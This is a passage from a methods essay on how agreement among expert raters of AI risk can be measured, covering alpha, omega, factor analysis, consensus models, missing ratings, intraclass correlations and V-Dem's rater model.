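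In the two-camp panel, each camp produces one eigenvalue of 8 (1 + 14 × 0.5), and the other 28 eigenvalues are 0.5 each. The panel therefore has two equally important dimensions, each accounting for 27% of the variance.

Now suppose the camps disagree, and ratings from experts in different camps correlate at −0.2. The mean correlation falls to 0.14, but alpha is still 0.83. The two largest eigenvalues are now 11 and 5. The larger one corresponds to a weighted sum that counts one camp's ratings positively and the other's negatively, so the panel's ratings vary mainly along the disagreement between the camps. The panel's mean rating corresponds to the smaller eigenvalue. The two camps' mean ratings correlate at −0.38.

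Alpha stays high because it is the average result of splitting the panel in half in every possible way. There are about 78 million ways to split 30 experts into two groups of 15, and only one separates the camps. Nearly all the others mix the camps, so the two halves resemble each other. *Coefficients Alpha, Beta, Omega, and the GLB* (Revelle and Zinbarg, 2009) discusses a coefficient called beta, which is the result for the worst split and is zero when the camps are unrelated.

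### Omega and unequal weights

Some experts will track the true level more closely than others, even if they all share one construct. Widaman and Revelle recommend the coefficient omega in that case. For a single factor,

$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2 + \sum_i \sigma^2_{e_i}}$$

where *w* is an expert's weight, σ² is the variance of that expert's error, and the true level has a variance of 1. Suppose four experts have weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and each expert's ratings have a total variance of 1. The weights add up to 2.4, which is 5.76 when squared. The error variances are 0.19, 0.36, 0.75 and 0.96, or 2.26 in total. Omega is therefore 5.76/8.02 = 0.72, compared with an alpha of 0.67.

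This version of omega doesn't assume equal weights, but it still assumes a single factor, unrelated errors and a straight-line relationship between the factor and the ratings. An analyst has to fit a factor model to obtain the weights, and can then check whether the model fits.

Omega also has two versions for data with several factors. Omega total counts variance from every factor that experts share, including factors shared only within one camp. Omega hierarchical counts only variance from the general factor that the whole panel shares. Revelle and Zinbarg calculated both for Sijtsma's six-item tests. For the test with two unrelated groups of items, omega total was 0.67 and omega hierarchical was zero. For the test with three unrelated pairs of items, omega total was 0.89, while omega hierarchical was 0.05 by one method and zero by another.

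Omega hierarchical is more informative than omega total for a divided panel. If ratings from experts in different camps correlated at 0.1, and that correlation came from one factor that all 30 experts weighted equally, alpha would be 0.93 and omega total 0.95. Omega hierarchical would be 0.32, so only about a third of the variance in the panel's mean would come from something that all the experts shared. If a paper reports "omega" without saying which, the figure could be either one.

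Sijtsma had recommended a different replacement for alpha, the greatest lower bound, which is the lowest reliability consistent with the observed covariances. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) retreated from that advice in *Part II*, the sequel to the 2009 paper. In simulations by Oosterwijk and colleagues, 78% to 100% of estimates of this bound exceeded the true reliability, even with samples of 1,000.

### What the defenders of alpha defend

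Sijtsma and Pfadt still consider alpha useful as a lower limit on reliability, by which they mean how closely a set of scores would match a second set obtained under the same conditions. They regard a slight underestimate as a mild safeguard against optimism. Alpha is close to the reliability when the data have roughly one dimension, but it may be far below when they have several. Their extreme example is a total of shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. A second measurement would give nearly the same total, so reliability is high, but alpha is close to zero because the three measures hardly correlate. Three experts with firm but unrelated views would also produce a reliable total and an alpha near zero.

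Critics of alpha object that it can exceed the reliability when errors are correlated, as they might be if ten experts had read the same alarming report. Sijtsma and Pfadt reply that classical test theory counts any such shared influence as part of the true score. Alpha then remains a lower limit on reliability, but the limit is less useful for expert surveys because that reliability includes the report's influence.

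*A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* (2021) points out that Cronbach did not accept the lower-limit reading. He interpreted alpha as the expected correlation with a second sample from the same pool, which is closer to what readers of a survey want to know. On this reading, alpha does fairly well even for the two opposed camps. If someone recruited another 30 experts, 15 from each camp, the two panels' mean ratings would correlate at 0.90. But if the new panel had 25 from one camp and 5 from the other, the correlation would be 0.65. The ranking of risks therefore depends heavily on whom the organisers invited, and an alpha of 0.83 does not show this.

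None of these authors defends alpha as evidence of a single construct. Sijtsma and colleagues, who defend sum scores, point out that classical test theory allows every item to measure something different. Cortina thinks alpha can measure the strength of a dimension once other evidence has established that there is only one. Without that evidence, he argues, a test with a high alpha measures something consistently, but nobody knows what. Sijtsma and Pfadt advise researchers to use factor analysis or a similar method to look for subsets, then calculate alpha for each one. For the two-camp panel, that would mean publishing two sets of mean ratings, each with an alpha of 0.94.

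### Factor analysis of experts

Factor analysis uses the full pattern of correlations between experts, which alpha reduces to an average. The analyst correlates every pair of experts across the risks, then looks for a small number of dimensions that can reproduce those correlations. Each expert has a loading on each dimension, and this loading corresponds to the weight in the basic model. Psychologists have long used a version of this approach, called Q methodology, to find groups of people with similar viewpoints.

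A single construct should produce one dominant dimension on which nearly all the experts have positive loadings. The signs of the loadings matter as much as the size of the dimension, because the panel with opposed camps also has a dominant dimension, but with 15 positive loadings and 15 negative ones.

Researchers have not agreed on how large a dimension must be to count as dominant. Hattie cites a rule that the first component should account for at least 40% of the total variance, but notes that its proposers gave no rationale. Across Sijtsma's seven single-factor tests, the first component's share fell from 67% to 20% as the items became noisier, so four of the tests would have failed this rule. Sijtsma preferred to calculate the share of common variance, which excludes variance unique to each item. One factor accounted for 100% of the common variance in all seven tests, 50% in the test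 with two groups of items, and 33% in the one with three pairs.

Random data also produce some large eigenvalues, and parallel analysis accounts for this. The analyst generates many random datasets of the same size as the real one and keeps only the dimensions whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random data. *Psychometric properties of the smartphone addiction scale-short version (SAS-SV)* (2025) applied this method to a questionnaire for Honduran university students. The first two eigenvalues were 6.10 and 1.07, and the random benchmarks were 1.27 and 1.19, so the researchers kept one dimension. An older rule, which keeps every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1, would have kept two. But when they fitted a one-factor model, two measures of fit were acceptable and another was not.

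Shuffling each expert's scores among the risks is a sensible way to create the random data for ratings of AI risk. It preserves how each expert uses the scale and removes only the connection between experts' scores.

The greatest difficulty is usually the number of risks. With 24 risks, each expert has 24 scores, and once the analyst subtracts that expert's average, only 23 can vary freely. The correlation matrix therefore has at most 23 nonzero eigenvalues, however many experts take part. With 200 experts, those eigenvalues must add up to 200, so they would average 8.7 even if everyone answered at random, and the largest would typically be about 15. An analyst who applied the older rule to these random answers would find many dimensions.

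The individual correlations are also imprecise. Across 24 risks, the correlation between two experts with unrelated views has a standard error of about 0.21, which is as large as the mean correlation of 0.2 in the earlier table. Standard maximum-likelihood factor analysis also requires more risks than experts. Recruiting more experts would not solve either problem, so researchers would need a longer list of risks or a simpler model, such as one that gives all the experts in a camp the same weight.

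### Cultural consensus theory

Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed a model for anthropologists who ask people questions about their culture without knowing the right answers. It has three main assumptions:

- All the respondents share one set of correct answers, which the researcher doesn't know.
- Each respondent answers independently, so only the shared answers make two people agree.
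- Each respondent has a constant level of competence, *D*, which is the probability of knowing the answer to any given question.

A respondent who doesn't know an answer guesses among the *L* options. Two respondents therefore give matching answers with probability

$$M_{ij} = D_i D_j + \frac{1 - D_i D_j}{L}$$

On true-or-false questions, two people with competences of 0.8 and 0.6 should match 74% of the time. Correcting for guessing gives 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48, which is the product of 0.8 and 0.6. Since every corrected match rate is a product of two competences, the table of these rates has a single-factor structure, and factor analysis can recover each person's competence without an answer key. The researcher then estimates the key, giving more weight to more competent respondents.

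For ratings, researchers generally use an informal version that replaces corrected matches with correlations and competences with loadings on the first factor. By convention, they accept a single culture if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second and few or no competence scores are negative. A negative score makes no sense as a probability of knowing the answer. One negative score can mean that an expert reversed the scale, but several suggest that the panel has more than one set of answers. The two-camp panels fail the test with ratios of 1 and 2.2, and when the camps are opposed, half the experts also have negative scores, though which half is arbitrary.

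The 3:1 convention can be wrong in both directions. If experts in different camps correlated at 0.27 instead of zero, the eigenvalues would be about 12 and 4, and the panel would pass even though correlations within camps would still be almost twice those between camps. A panel of 30 experts who share one construct and correlate at 0.2 would have a ratio of 8.5 if the list of risks were very long. With 24 risks, noise would reduce the ratio to roughly 2.5, so the panel would often fail.

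Later versions of the theory allow several answer keys and estimate which one each respondent uses, or account for differences in how respondents use the rating scale. These versions suit expert panels better, but they require estimating more parameters from the same short list of risks.

"Competence" is also a misleading word for experts on AI risk. The model assumes that the shared answers are correct and measures how closely each expert follows them. An expert who knows of a danger that colleagues have missed would receive a low score, and the model would give that expert's ratings less weight when estimating the answers.

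### Testing for groups of experts

An analyst can look for camps directly with a latent-class model, which assumes that the panel contains a small number of hidden groups, each with its own probabilities of giving each score to each risk. The analyst fits models with one group, two groups and so on, estimating the size of each group and each expert's chance of belonging to it, and compares the models using a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

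This analysis treats the experts as the sample, so a large panel helps, whereas it doesn't in factor analysis of experts. But fitting the model takes a lot of data. On a five-point scale, each group has four free probabilities per risk. A list of 24 risks therefore requires 96 per group, which is far too many to estimate from a panel of 30. The groups may also reflect only how people use the scale, with high scorers in one and low scorers in the other. Subtracting each expert's average first reduces this problem, but it also discards any real difference in how dangerous the experts think AI is overall.

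If the groups are known in advance, such as academics and company researchers, analysts can test measurement invariance. This asks whether the questions work the same way in each group. The risks are now the items, as in an ordinary questionnaire, and the construct is something that varies between experts, such as general concern about AI. Analysts usually add restrictions in steps:

1. The same risks reflect the same factors in both groups.
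2. Each risk also has the same weight in both groups, so a given increase in concern raises its score by the same amount.
3. Each risk also has the same baseline, so academics and company researchers with equal concern give it the same score on average.

If a restriction makes the model fit much worse, the groups differ at that step. Comparing the groups' average level of concern requires all three restrictions to hold. If only the third fails, and only for cyberattacks, then one group rates cyberattacks higher than its general concern would predict. That group might read the question differently or know something the other group doesn't, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

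Researchers need a model that fits before they make any such comparison. *Measurement Invariance of the Prosocial Behavior Scale in Three Hispanic Countries* first fitted a single-factor model to 16 items and let their loadings differ. The fit was satisfactory, but the loadings ranged from 0.50 to 0.81, so the factor accounted for 25% of the variance in one item and 66% in another. A model with equal loadings would have described the scale poorly, even though the scale had one dimension.

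Invariance tests need many people in every group, so finding no difference between 15 academics and 15 company researchers is weak evidence that there is none. The tests also cover only the groups that someone chose to compare.

### When the rating scales agree and the raters do not

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, collected ratings of counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for an AI system to reach a different prediction. For example, an explanation might describe which features of a mushroom would have to differ for a classifier to label it edible. Each of the 167 participants, all members of the public, rated 12 explanations from a set of 85. For each explanation, they answered five questions about whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was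 understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

Across the five questions, alpha was 0.88, and the first component accounted for 74.1% of the variance. The researchers concluded that the questions measured one coherent notion of perceived quality and averaged them into a single score. They described the agreement between individual raters, ICC(2,1), as low. Averaging over the roughly 24 raters for each explanation raised reliability, but only to a modest level.

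These results are compatible because alpha measures consistency across questions, while the ICC measures agreement between participants. Alpha is high if someone who finds an explanation plausible also tends to find it satisfying and detailed enough. The ICC is high if different people give the same explanation similar scores. Alpha could therefore be high and the ICC low if each participant had a coherent idea of quality that nobody else shared. A high alpha could also come partly from response habits, such as a tendency to answer "yes" to all five questions.

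Liedeker and colleagues also compared the ratings with computer-measured properties of the explanations. For the mushroom data, participants tended to prefer explanations that changed fewer features, with correlations as strong as −0.64. For the obesity data, they tended to prefer explanations that changed more diverse features and covered more of what mattered to the model, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.52. These figures are imprecise because each dataset had only 30 explanations, but they suggest that "quality" may have meant different things for different datasets despite the high alpha.

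A survey of AI experts could easily produce the same combination of results. If it asked for the likelihood, severity and urgency of each risk, the three answers might correlate strongly within each expert, and the researchers could reasonably combine them into one score per expert. They would still need to compare the experts with one another before averaging their scores across the panel.

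## Missing ratings and differences in how experts use a scale

Experts are harder to compare when they have not all rated the same risks. They skip questions outside their field, tick "don't know" or run out of time, and organisers of long surveys often give each expert only part of the list. The survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues also has gaps, which a later section covers. Offsets, which are experts' tendencies to rate all risks higher or lower than others do, don't affect the ranking of risks in a complete table. When there are gaps, each mean comes from a different set of experts, so offsets can change the ranking or hide it.

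### Two experts and three risks

Suppose Risks 1, 2 and 3 have true severities of 2, 3 and 4. Expert H adds 2 points to every rating and rates only Risks 1 and 2. Expert L adds nothing and rates only Risks 2 and 3.

| | Risk 1 | Risk 2 | Risk 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True severity | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert H | 4 | 5 | – |
| Expert L | – | 3 | 4 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three means are 4, although neither expert made a single error apart from H's constant offset.

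This can be repaired because both experts rated Risk 2. H scored it two points higher than L did, so their offsets differ by 2. Subtracting 2 from H's ratings gives 2 and 3 for Risks 1 and 2, and L's ratings give 3 and 4 for Risks 2 and 3. This restores the order and spacing of the risks but doesn't establish their level, because adding 2 to L's ratings instead would give 4, 5 and 6 and fit the table equally well.

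If L had skipped Risk 2, the means would be 4, 5 and 4, and analysts couldn't correct them from the ratings alone, because H may have an offset of 2 or Risks 1 and 2 may be as severe as H's scores suggest. Adding a hundred experts wouldn't help if each rated only Risk 3 or only Risks 1 and 2. Analysts would need information from outside the table. For example, if they knew that the organisers had split a large panel into these two groups at random, they could expect the average offset to be about the same in both.

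Two experts can also be linked through a third who has rated a risk in common with each of them. But real ratings contain error, so a single shared risk gives only a rough estimate of the gap between two experts' offsets. With the error variance of 0.222 from the earlier panel of A, B and C, the standard error of that estimate is 0.67 of a point with one shared risk and 0.21 with ten. When experts are linked through a chain of others, the errors of the links add up.

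Even a precise estimate of the gap doesn't show whether H gives higher ratings than L for the same level of perceived risk or believes AI is more dangerous. If H believes AI is more dangerous, subtracting the gap removes part of H's opinion.

### Why a rating is missing

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data.

- **Missing completely at random:** whether a rating is absent has nothing to do with any rating, given or withheld. This holds if a computer assigns each expert 8 of 24 risks at random and everyone completes their share.
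- **Missing at random:** whether a rating is absent depends only on information that the researchers have. Lawyers may skip cyberattacks more often than security researchers do, but the lawyers who skip would have given the same scores, on average, as the lawyers who answer.
- **Missing not at random:** whether a rating is absent depends on what the rating would have been, even after accounting for everything on record. This happens when experts tick "don't know" because they find a risk too far-fetched to score.

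The term "missing at random" is confusing because it covers gaps that follow an obvious pattern, as long as the pattern can be corrected for. Suppose a panel has 40 security researchers and 60 lawyers. All the security researchers rate cyberattacks, with a mean of 4, but only 20 of the lawyers do, with a mean of 3. The raw mean is 3.67. Weighting each field's mean by its share of the panel gives 3.4, which is what the full panel would have produced if the other 40 lawyers had the same average rating as the 20 who answered.

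No such correction is available for ratings that are missing not at random. Suppose half of 100 experts would score loss of control over AI at 5, and half would score it at 2. Everyone in the worried half answers, but 30 of the others tick "don't know". The 70 recorded ratings average 4.14, compared with 3.5 for the full panel. Analysts can't detect this difference from the recorded ratings, which would be the same if all 30 would have answered 5. They can only calculate a range for the full mean, from 3.2 if all 30 would have answered 1 to 4.4 if all 30 would have answered 5.

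Missing ratings are called ignorable when likelihood-based methods, described below, can give valid estimates without a model of why the ratings are missing. *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* (Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2025) treats gaps that researchers plan in advance as ignorable. Unplanned gaps are also ignorable if the ratings are missing at random, but the paper notes that researchers will rarely know exactly why ratings are missing. Recording more about each expert, such as field, employer and self-rated confidence, can help, because each may explain some of the gaps.

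### Deleting, pairing and filling in

The simplest remedy is listwise deletion, which means analysing only complete cases. This can discard most of the data even when few ratings are missing. If 30 experts rate 24 risks and each rating has a 10% chance of being absent, only about one risk will have ratings from all 30 experts. Keeping only the experts who rated every risk would leave two or three people. They may also be unusual, either in knowing the whole field or in being willing to guess.

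Pairwise deletion uses more of the ratings by correlating each pair of experts over the risks they both rated. But if each expert rates a random 8 of 24 risks, two experts share fewer than three on average, and a correlation based on two risks is always 1 or −1 (or undefined, if an expert gave both the same score).

The correlations may also contradict one another, because each comes from a different set of risks. Suppose expert A's ratings correlate at 0.8 with B's and at 0.8 with C's, while B's and C's correlate at −0.5. This is impossible in a complete table, where B's and C's ratings would have to correlate at 0.28 or more. The matrix of these three correlations has an eigenvalue of −0.41, which would mean that some weighted sum of the experts' ratings has a negative variance. Factor analysis of such a matrix may fail, or the software may adjust the correlations until they are possible,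 leaving the analyst with correlations that no pair of experts produced.

Krippendorff's alpha handles gaps differently, by comparing scores only within risks that have at least two. Take the panel of A, B and C again and delete three ratings:

| | Risk 1 | Risk 2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Expert B | – | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Expert C | 1 | 3 | 2 | – |

B's 5 for Risk 4 has no other score to pair with, so it drops out and eight scores remain. The average squared gap between scores for the same risk is 0 for Risk 1, 0.67 for Risk 2 and 2 for Risk 3, which averages 1.0 when weighted by the number of scores for each risk. The average squared gap between any two of the eight scores is 2.25, so alpha is 1 − 1/2.25 = 0.56, compared with 0.69 for the complete table. Observed disagreement is unchanged, but alpha fell because the most severe risk dropped out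 and the remaining scores vary less. Alpha can be computed with missing ratings, but they still affect it, and experts who all avoid the same extreme risk will appear to agree less. Alpha also doesn't use the overlap between experts to estimate their offsets.

Multiple imputation fills the gaps, but does so many times over to reflect uncertainty about what the absent ratings would have been:

1. Fit a model that predicts ratings from the observed data.
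2. Use it to create perhaps 20 completed tables, adding random error to each prediction and varying the model's own estimates between tables.
3. Calculate the mean or coefficient of interest in each table.
4. Average the results, and add the variation between tables to the ordinary sampling error.

Filling each gap once with the risk's mean is easier, but it makes the experts look more alike than they are. Multiple imputation avoids this, but it usually assumes that ratings are missing at random. An analyst can easily test that assumption by lowering all the imputed "don't know" ratings by one point, then by two, and seeing how far they must fall before the ranking changes.

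Filling in missing ratings can make the test of agreement circular. Twenty-four risks are too few to estimate a detailed model that predicts each expert's scores from those of 29 others, so the imputation model has to be simple. If it assumes one construct plus an offset for each expert, the filled-in scores will follow that pattern, and the completed table will look more like a single construct than it would have with the experts' real ratings.

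### Intraclass correlations for incomplete tables

The mean squares used earlier to calculate an intraclass correlation (ICC) require a complete table, in which every expert has rated every risk. A mixed model can estimate the same variances for risks, experts and error when some ratings are missing. Software searches for the variances that make the observed ratings most probable. This approach is called full-information maximum likelihood because it uses every recorded rating, and it doesn't fill in the missing ones.

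The analyst must then decide how much of the expert variance to count as error. A consistency coefficient normally counts none of it, but in a table with gaps, some of that variance affects the comparison between risks. Putka, Le and colleagues (2008), in *Ill-structured measurement designs in organizational research*, proposed a coefficient called G(*q*,*k*) that counts the right share:

$$G(q,k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{risk}}{\sigma^2_{risk} + q\,\sigma^2_{expert} + \sigma^2_{error}/\hat{k}}$$

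Here *k̂* is the harmonic mean of the number of experts who rated each risk, and *q* measures how little the sets of experts overlap. *q* equals 1/*k̂* minus the average of a ratio calculated for every pair of risks. The ratio is the number of experts who rated both risks, divided by the product of the number who rated the first and the number who rated the second.

For H and L, Risks 1 and 2 share one expert, which gives 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5. Risks 2 and 3 also share one expert and get 0.5, while Risks 1 and 3 share none and get 0. The average of the three values is 0.33. The risks have one, two and one experts, so *k̂* is 1.2 and 1/*k̂* is 0.83. Subtracting 0.33 from 0.83 gives *q* = 0.5, so half of the expert variance counts as error. If every expert had rated every risk, *q* would be zero.

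A more typical survey might assign each of 30 experts 8 of 24 risks, so that every risk gets ten ratings. Random assignment then gives a *q* of about 0.07. With the variances from the panel of A, B and C, offsets add 0.019 to an error variance of 0.022, nearly doubling it. The effect on reliability depends on how far apart the risks are. If the risk variance were only 0.1, reliability would be 0.71, compared with 0.82 if ten experts had rated every risk.

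Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, use this formula to show that a consistency coefficient approaches an agreement coefficient as overlap shrinks, and that the two are identical when no two risks share an expert. Researchers who only want a ranking therefore have a reason to get as many experts as possible to rate every risk. Overlap makes no difference to absolute agreement, because offsets count fully as error either way. Ten Hove and colleagues also warn against treating an incomplete table as complete or as if every risk had its own separate experts.

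Putka and colleagues found in simulations that G(*q*,*k*) was always at least as precise as the traditional estimators. Its advantage grew with the overlap between raters and with the size of their offsets relative to the true differences. We would expect this, since the ordinary one-way ICC already suits a table with no overlap.

Ten Hove and colleagues tested ways of estimating the variances themselves. They simulated 48 conditions with 1,000 datasets each. A dataset had either 30 or 200 subjects. Every subject received ratings from 2 or 3 raters, chosen at random from a pool of 3, 5 or 10, so between 0% and 80% of the ratings were missing. The simulation also varied the raters' offsets and errors.

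| Method | Agreement ICC | Consistency ICC | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way analysis of variance | Accurate | Too low | Not compared |
| Bayesian mixed model | Too low with 30 subjects | Accurate | About a minute |
| Maximum likelihood, mixed model | Accurate | Accurate | A few seconds |
| Maximum likelihood, factor model | Accurate | Too high with 80% missing | Seconds to several hours |

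The mixed model fitted by maximum likelihood clearly performed best, though its confidence intervals were sometimes too narrow when most ratings were missing. The results hardly changed in a further test where one rater scored every subject and the others scored a sample.

In one real example, six raters assessed the communication skills of 29 student clinicians, with two raters for each student. Although two thirds of the possible ratings were missing, the model could still separate the raters' offsets from the rest of the error. It gave single-rater ICCs of 0.72 for agreement and 0.82 for consistency. However, the interval for agreement ran from 0.47 to 0.90, so agreement could have been anywhere from poor to excellent.

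These results are encouraging for surveys that assign risks at random, but they don't cover all the conditions of an AI risk panel. The simulated scores were continuous, and all the missing ratings were planned. An earlier version of the study, *How to estimate ICCs for interrater reliability from incomplete designs*, also simulated yes-or-no ratings, for which Bayesian estimation was more accurate but slow. Expert panels also tend to have many raters and few risks, the reverse of the simulated designs. They rate perhaps two dozen risks, fewer than the smallest number of subjects in the main simulation.

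### Models of how each expert uses the scale

An offset only crudely describes how someone uses a five-point scale. H could not have rated Risk 3 two points above its true severity, because the scale stops at 5. Another expert may avoid 1 and 5, or require far more evidence for a 4 than for a 3. Item response models allow for this by predicting the probability of each possible score.

The many-facet Rasch model is among the simplest. It gives the odds that expert *i* scores risk *j* at level *k* and not one level lower:

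$$\ln\frac{P_{ijk}}{P_{ij(k-1)}} = T_j + a_i - \tau_k$$

*T* is the risk's severity, *a* is the expert's offset, and τ is the difficulty of the step from one score to the next. Suppose a risk's severity equals the difficulty of the step from 3 to 4. An expert with no offset is equally likely to choose either score, while an expert with an offset of 1 is 2.7 times as likely to choose 4 as 3. Because the offset changes the odds rather than the score itself, it can't move a rating beyond the end of the scale.

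In its basic form, the model assumes that all experts have the same thresholds between scale points and that their ratings respond equally strongly to severity. Extended versions estimate separate thresholds for each expert, which can describe someone who avoids the extremes, and a separate discrimination parameter, which plays the same role as the expert's weight in the basic model. These versions need more data. On a five-point scale, each expert has four thresholds and a discrimination parameter. If an expert rates only eight risks, those five parameters must be estimated from eight scores.

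Some rating habits need more parameters to model. *Rater effects*, a guest editorial, describes differential rater functioning, in which a rater's harshness depends on what they are rating. For example, a security specialist might score misuse risks strictly and everything else generously. A single offset would average the two habits and get both wrong. Such patterns are difficult to detect when each rater sees only a few cases. Wind, Jones and Grajeda (2023) observe that such sparse designs are common in practical assessments, but that relatively little research has examined how well different methods detect rater effects in them.

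### How V-Dem compares experts who rate different countries

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, has used models of this kind on a large and very incomplete table of ratings. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 5,000 experts have contributed and that the data cover 182 countries. The project aims for five experts per question in each country. Most experts rate only one country, so the ratings for France and Cambodia come from almost entirely different people.

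One question asks how free a country was from political killings in a given year, from 0 (systematic) to 4 (non-existent). Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, assume that each expert perceives the country's true level with some error, then compares that perception with personal thresholds. The probability of a given score is

$$P(\text{score}=k) = \Phi\big(\beta_i(\tau_{i,k}-T_j)\big) - \Phi\big(\beta_i(\tau_{i,k-1}-T_j)\big)$$

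where *T* is the true level for a country and year, the τs are expert *i*'s thresholds, β is that expert's reliability and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the true level is 0.6 and two experts each have a reliability of 2. One requires a level of 0.5 for a score of 3, and the other requires 0.9. The lenient expert has a 58% chance of scoring the country 3 or higher, and the strict one has a 27% chance, although they perceive the same facts equally well. If an expert's reliability is close to zero, the scores hardly depend on the country at all.

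The model estimates all these quantities together. Its estimate for a country is roughly an average of what the experts perceived, weighted towards the more reliable ones. The model doesn't allow negative reliability, so it can't represent an expert who reads the scale backwards, as Expert C did in the first invented table.

#### Linking the countries

Experts on the same country are easy to compare because they usually rate the same years, often more than a century. Comparisons between countries depend on experts who rate more than one country. V-Dem has 600 to 700 "bridge coders", who rate an average of 2.5 countries over long periods. About 350 "lateral coders" rated several extra countries, mostly for a single year. These coders play the same role as Risk 2 did for H and L.

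Some lateral coders saw a country quite differently from its regular experts, so its score jumped in the one year they had rated and fell back in the next. V-Dem now uses lateral coders' ratings to estimate thresholds but leaves them out of the country's score.

Even so, there are too few links, so the model fills the gaps with priors, which are starting estimates that the data can override. It assumes that an expert's thresholds are close to those of others who specialise in the same country, and that each country's thresholds are close to the world average. Pemstein and colleagues chose the values that set how close after much experimentation, and they call them somewhat arbitrary.

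V-Dem also had to choose a starting estimate for each country's level. The usual choice, the middle of the scale, pulled the Netherlands' estimates towards the middle in peaceful periods. The estimate fell in 2013–14, the only period in which every expert agreed that there had been no political killings. V-Dem now starts from the experts' average score, weighted by their stated confidence. In effect, the model adjusts this average where overlapping ratings justify it.

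#### Anchoring vignettes

Since 2015/16, V-Dem has also asked experts to rate anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary cases with no country or date. The first batch had 116 vignettes for 31 questions and went to 599 experts from 94 countries. Rating a vignette takes no specialist knowledge, so vignettes can link experts who have no real case in common. Everyone also works from the same facts, so if one expert scores a vignette 3 and another scores it 2, the most likely explanation is that they use the scale differently.

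Vignettes would help explain why Expert H's ratings are higher than L's. A survey of AI risks could describe an imaginary incident, such as a cyberattack that shuts ten hospitals for a week and causes 40 deaths, and ask how severe it is. If H scores the incident two points higher than L does, H probably gives higher scores for the same level of severity, and adjusting for that is reasonable. If they give it the same score but H rates the real risks higher, H probably believes those risks are worse, and the difference should stay in the data. A few vignettes would take each expert a couple of minutes.

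The method works only if experts understand each vignette in the same way and apply the same standards to it as to real cases. Vignettes can also be badly written. V-Dem checks whether experts put them in a consistent order, and in its 2018 update it replaced the worst-performing vignettes, about 20% of the total.

#### Experts with different reference points

V-Dem's data contain some evidence that background affects how experts score. Coppedge and colleagues tested many personal characteristics, including sex, age, education and employment, and found that only country of origin was consistently associated with ratings. Domestic experts judged more harshly than foreign ones, which may be because they have stricter standards or because they know about abuses that foreign experts miss. This doesn't establish that, say, European and Asian experts read a question differently, but it is a reason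 to check for such differences before pooling ratings from an international panel on AI.

Experts' use of a scale can also depend on the period they study. Specialists in the years before 1900 tended to score the early twentieth century higher than other experts did. Pemstein and colleagues think this is because most countries were less democratic before 1900, so these specialists had a lower standard of comparison. Experts who joined later and rated only recent decades also seemed to use different reference points. After V-Dem began asking new recruits to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well, the recruits' scores for recent years moved closer to those of experts who had rated the whole period.

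The same could happen when a survey gives each expert a random part of a list of AI risks. An expert who receives eight catastrophic risks may save the top score for the worst of them, while one who receives eight milder risks may use it freely. Their offsets would then depend on the risks they received, and the standard models don't allow for that. Showing every expert the full list first, or having them all rate the same two or three risks from across the range of severity, should reduce the problem.

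#### Tests against simple averages

*IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2018) compared item response models with simple averages, using real V-Dem ratings and simulated ratings whose true levels were known. The models did better than the averages when experts differed in reliability and in how they used the scale, and they generally remained accurate when experts did not.

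Their later study, *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys* (2023), generated data under several different assumptions and found a smaller advantage for the models. The mean did about as well as the models when expert error was low. The models did better when thresholds and reliability varied substantially, provided they grouped similar experts' thresholds together as V-Dem does. That grouping mattered more than using an item response model instead of a simpler one. The median generally did worse than the mean, which counts against publishing medians as the safer option, as some AI surveys do.

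Both authors work on V-Dem, and their simulations imitate its data, which has a few experts per country and little overlap in experts between countries. A panel of 100 people rating the same 24 risks would probably gain less from such a model, because many of the differences between experts would cancel out in the mean.

### What the models still assume

Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that their model largely assumes that experts have no systematic biases other than differences in thresholds, so it will reproduce any misconception that all the experts on a country share. They also acknowledge that scores for different countries may not be fully comparable, because too few experts rate more than one country.

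For AI risk, the most doubtful assumption is probably that each risk has a single true level. Suppose 20 experts rate risks by expected deaths and 10 by how hard the harm would be to reverse, and the two criteria are unrelated. A model with one construct would fit the larger group and estimate reliabilities near zero for the other ten. It would then give their ratings almost no weight, although there is nothing wrong with them, and the published ranking would be further from their views than a ranking by simple mean. Analysts therefore have to test for more than one construct before they fit a model of this kind.

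The models also assume that whether a score is missing depends only on the observed data. Consider an expert who usually scores half a point below the panel and declines to rate a risk that the others put at 4. The model treats the missing score as if it would have been about 3.5. If the expert declined because the scenario seemed absurd, the score might have been 1. Organisers could reduce this problem by replacing "don't know" with separate options for "outside my expertise" and "too implausible to rate". Analysts would then know which missing scores would have been low, and could test how much the results change when they set those scores to 1.

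## Controlled studies of experts rating the same AI outputs and threats

When experts rate different risks, it is hard to tell whether their scores differ because of the risks or because the experts disagree. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving every expert the same material and the same written scoring guide, or rubric. Such studies have mostly covered things that already exist, such as chatbot replies and software weaknesses. Agreement in them ranges from almost none to nearly complete.

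### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether psychiatrists agree about the safety and quality of AI replies to people with mental health problems. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering ten risks such as supporting suicidal thoughts, colluding with delusions and punishing behaviour linked to ADHD. The messages varied in clinical severity and in how directly the user described the problem. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered each message, producing 360 replies.

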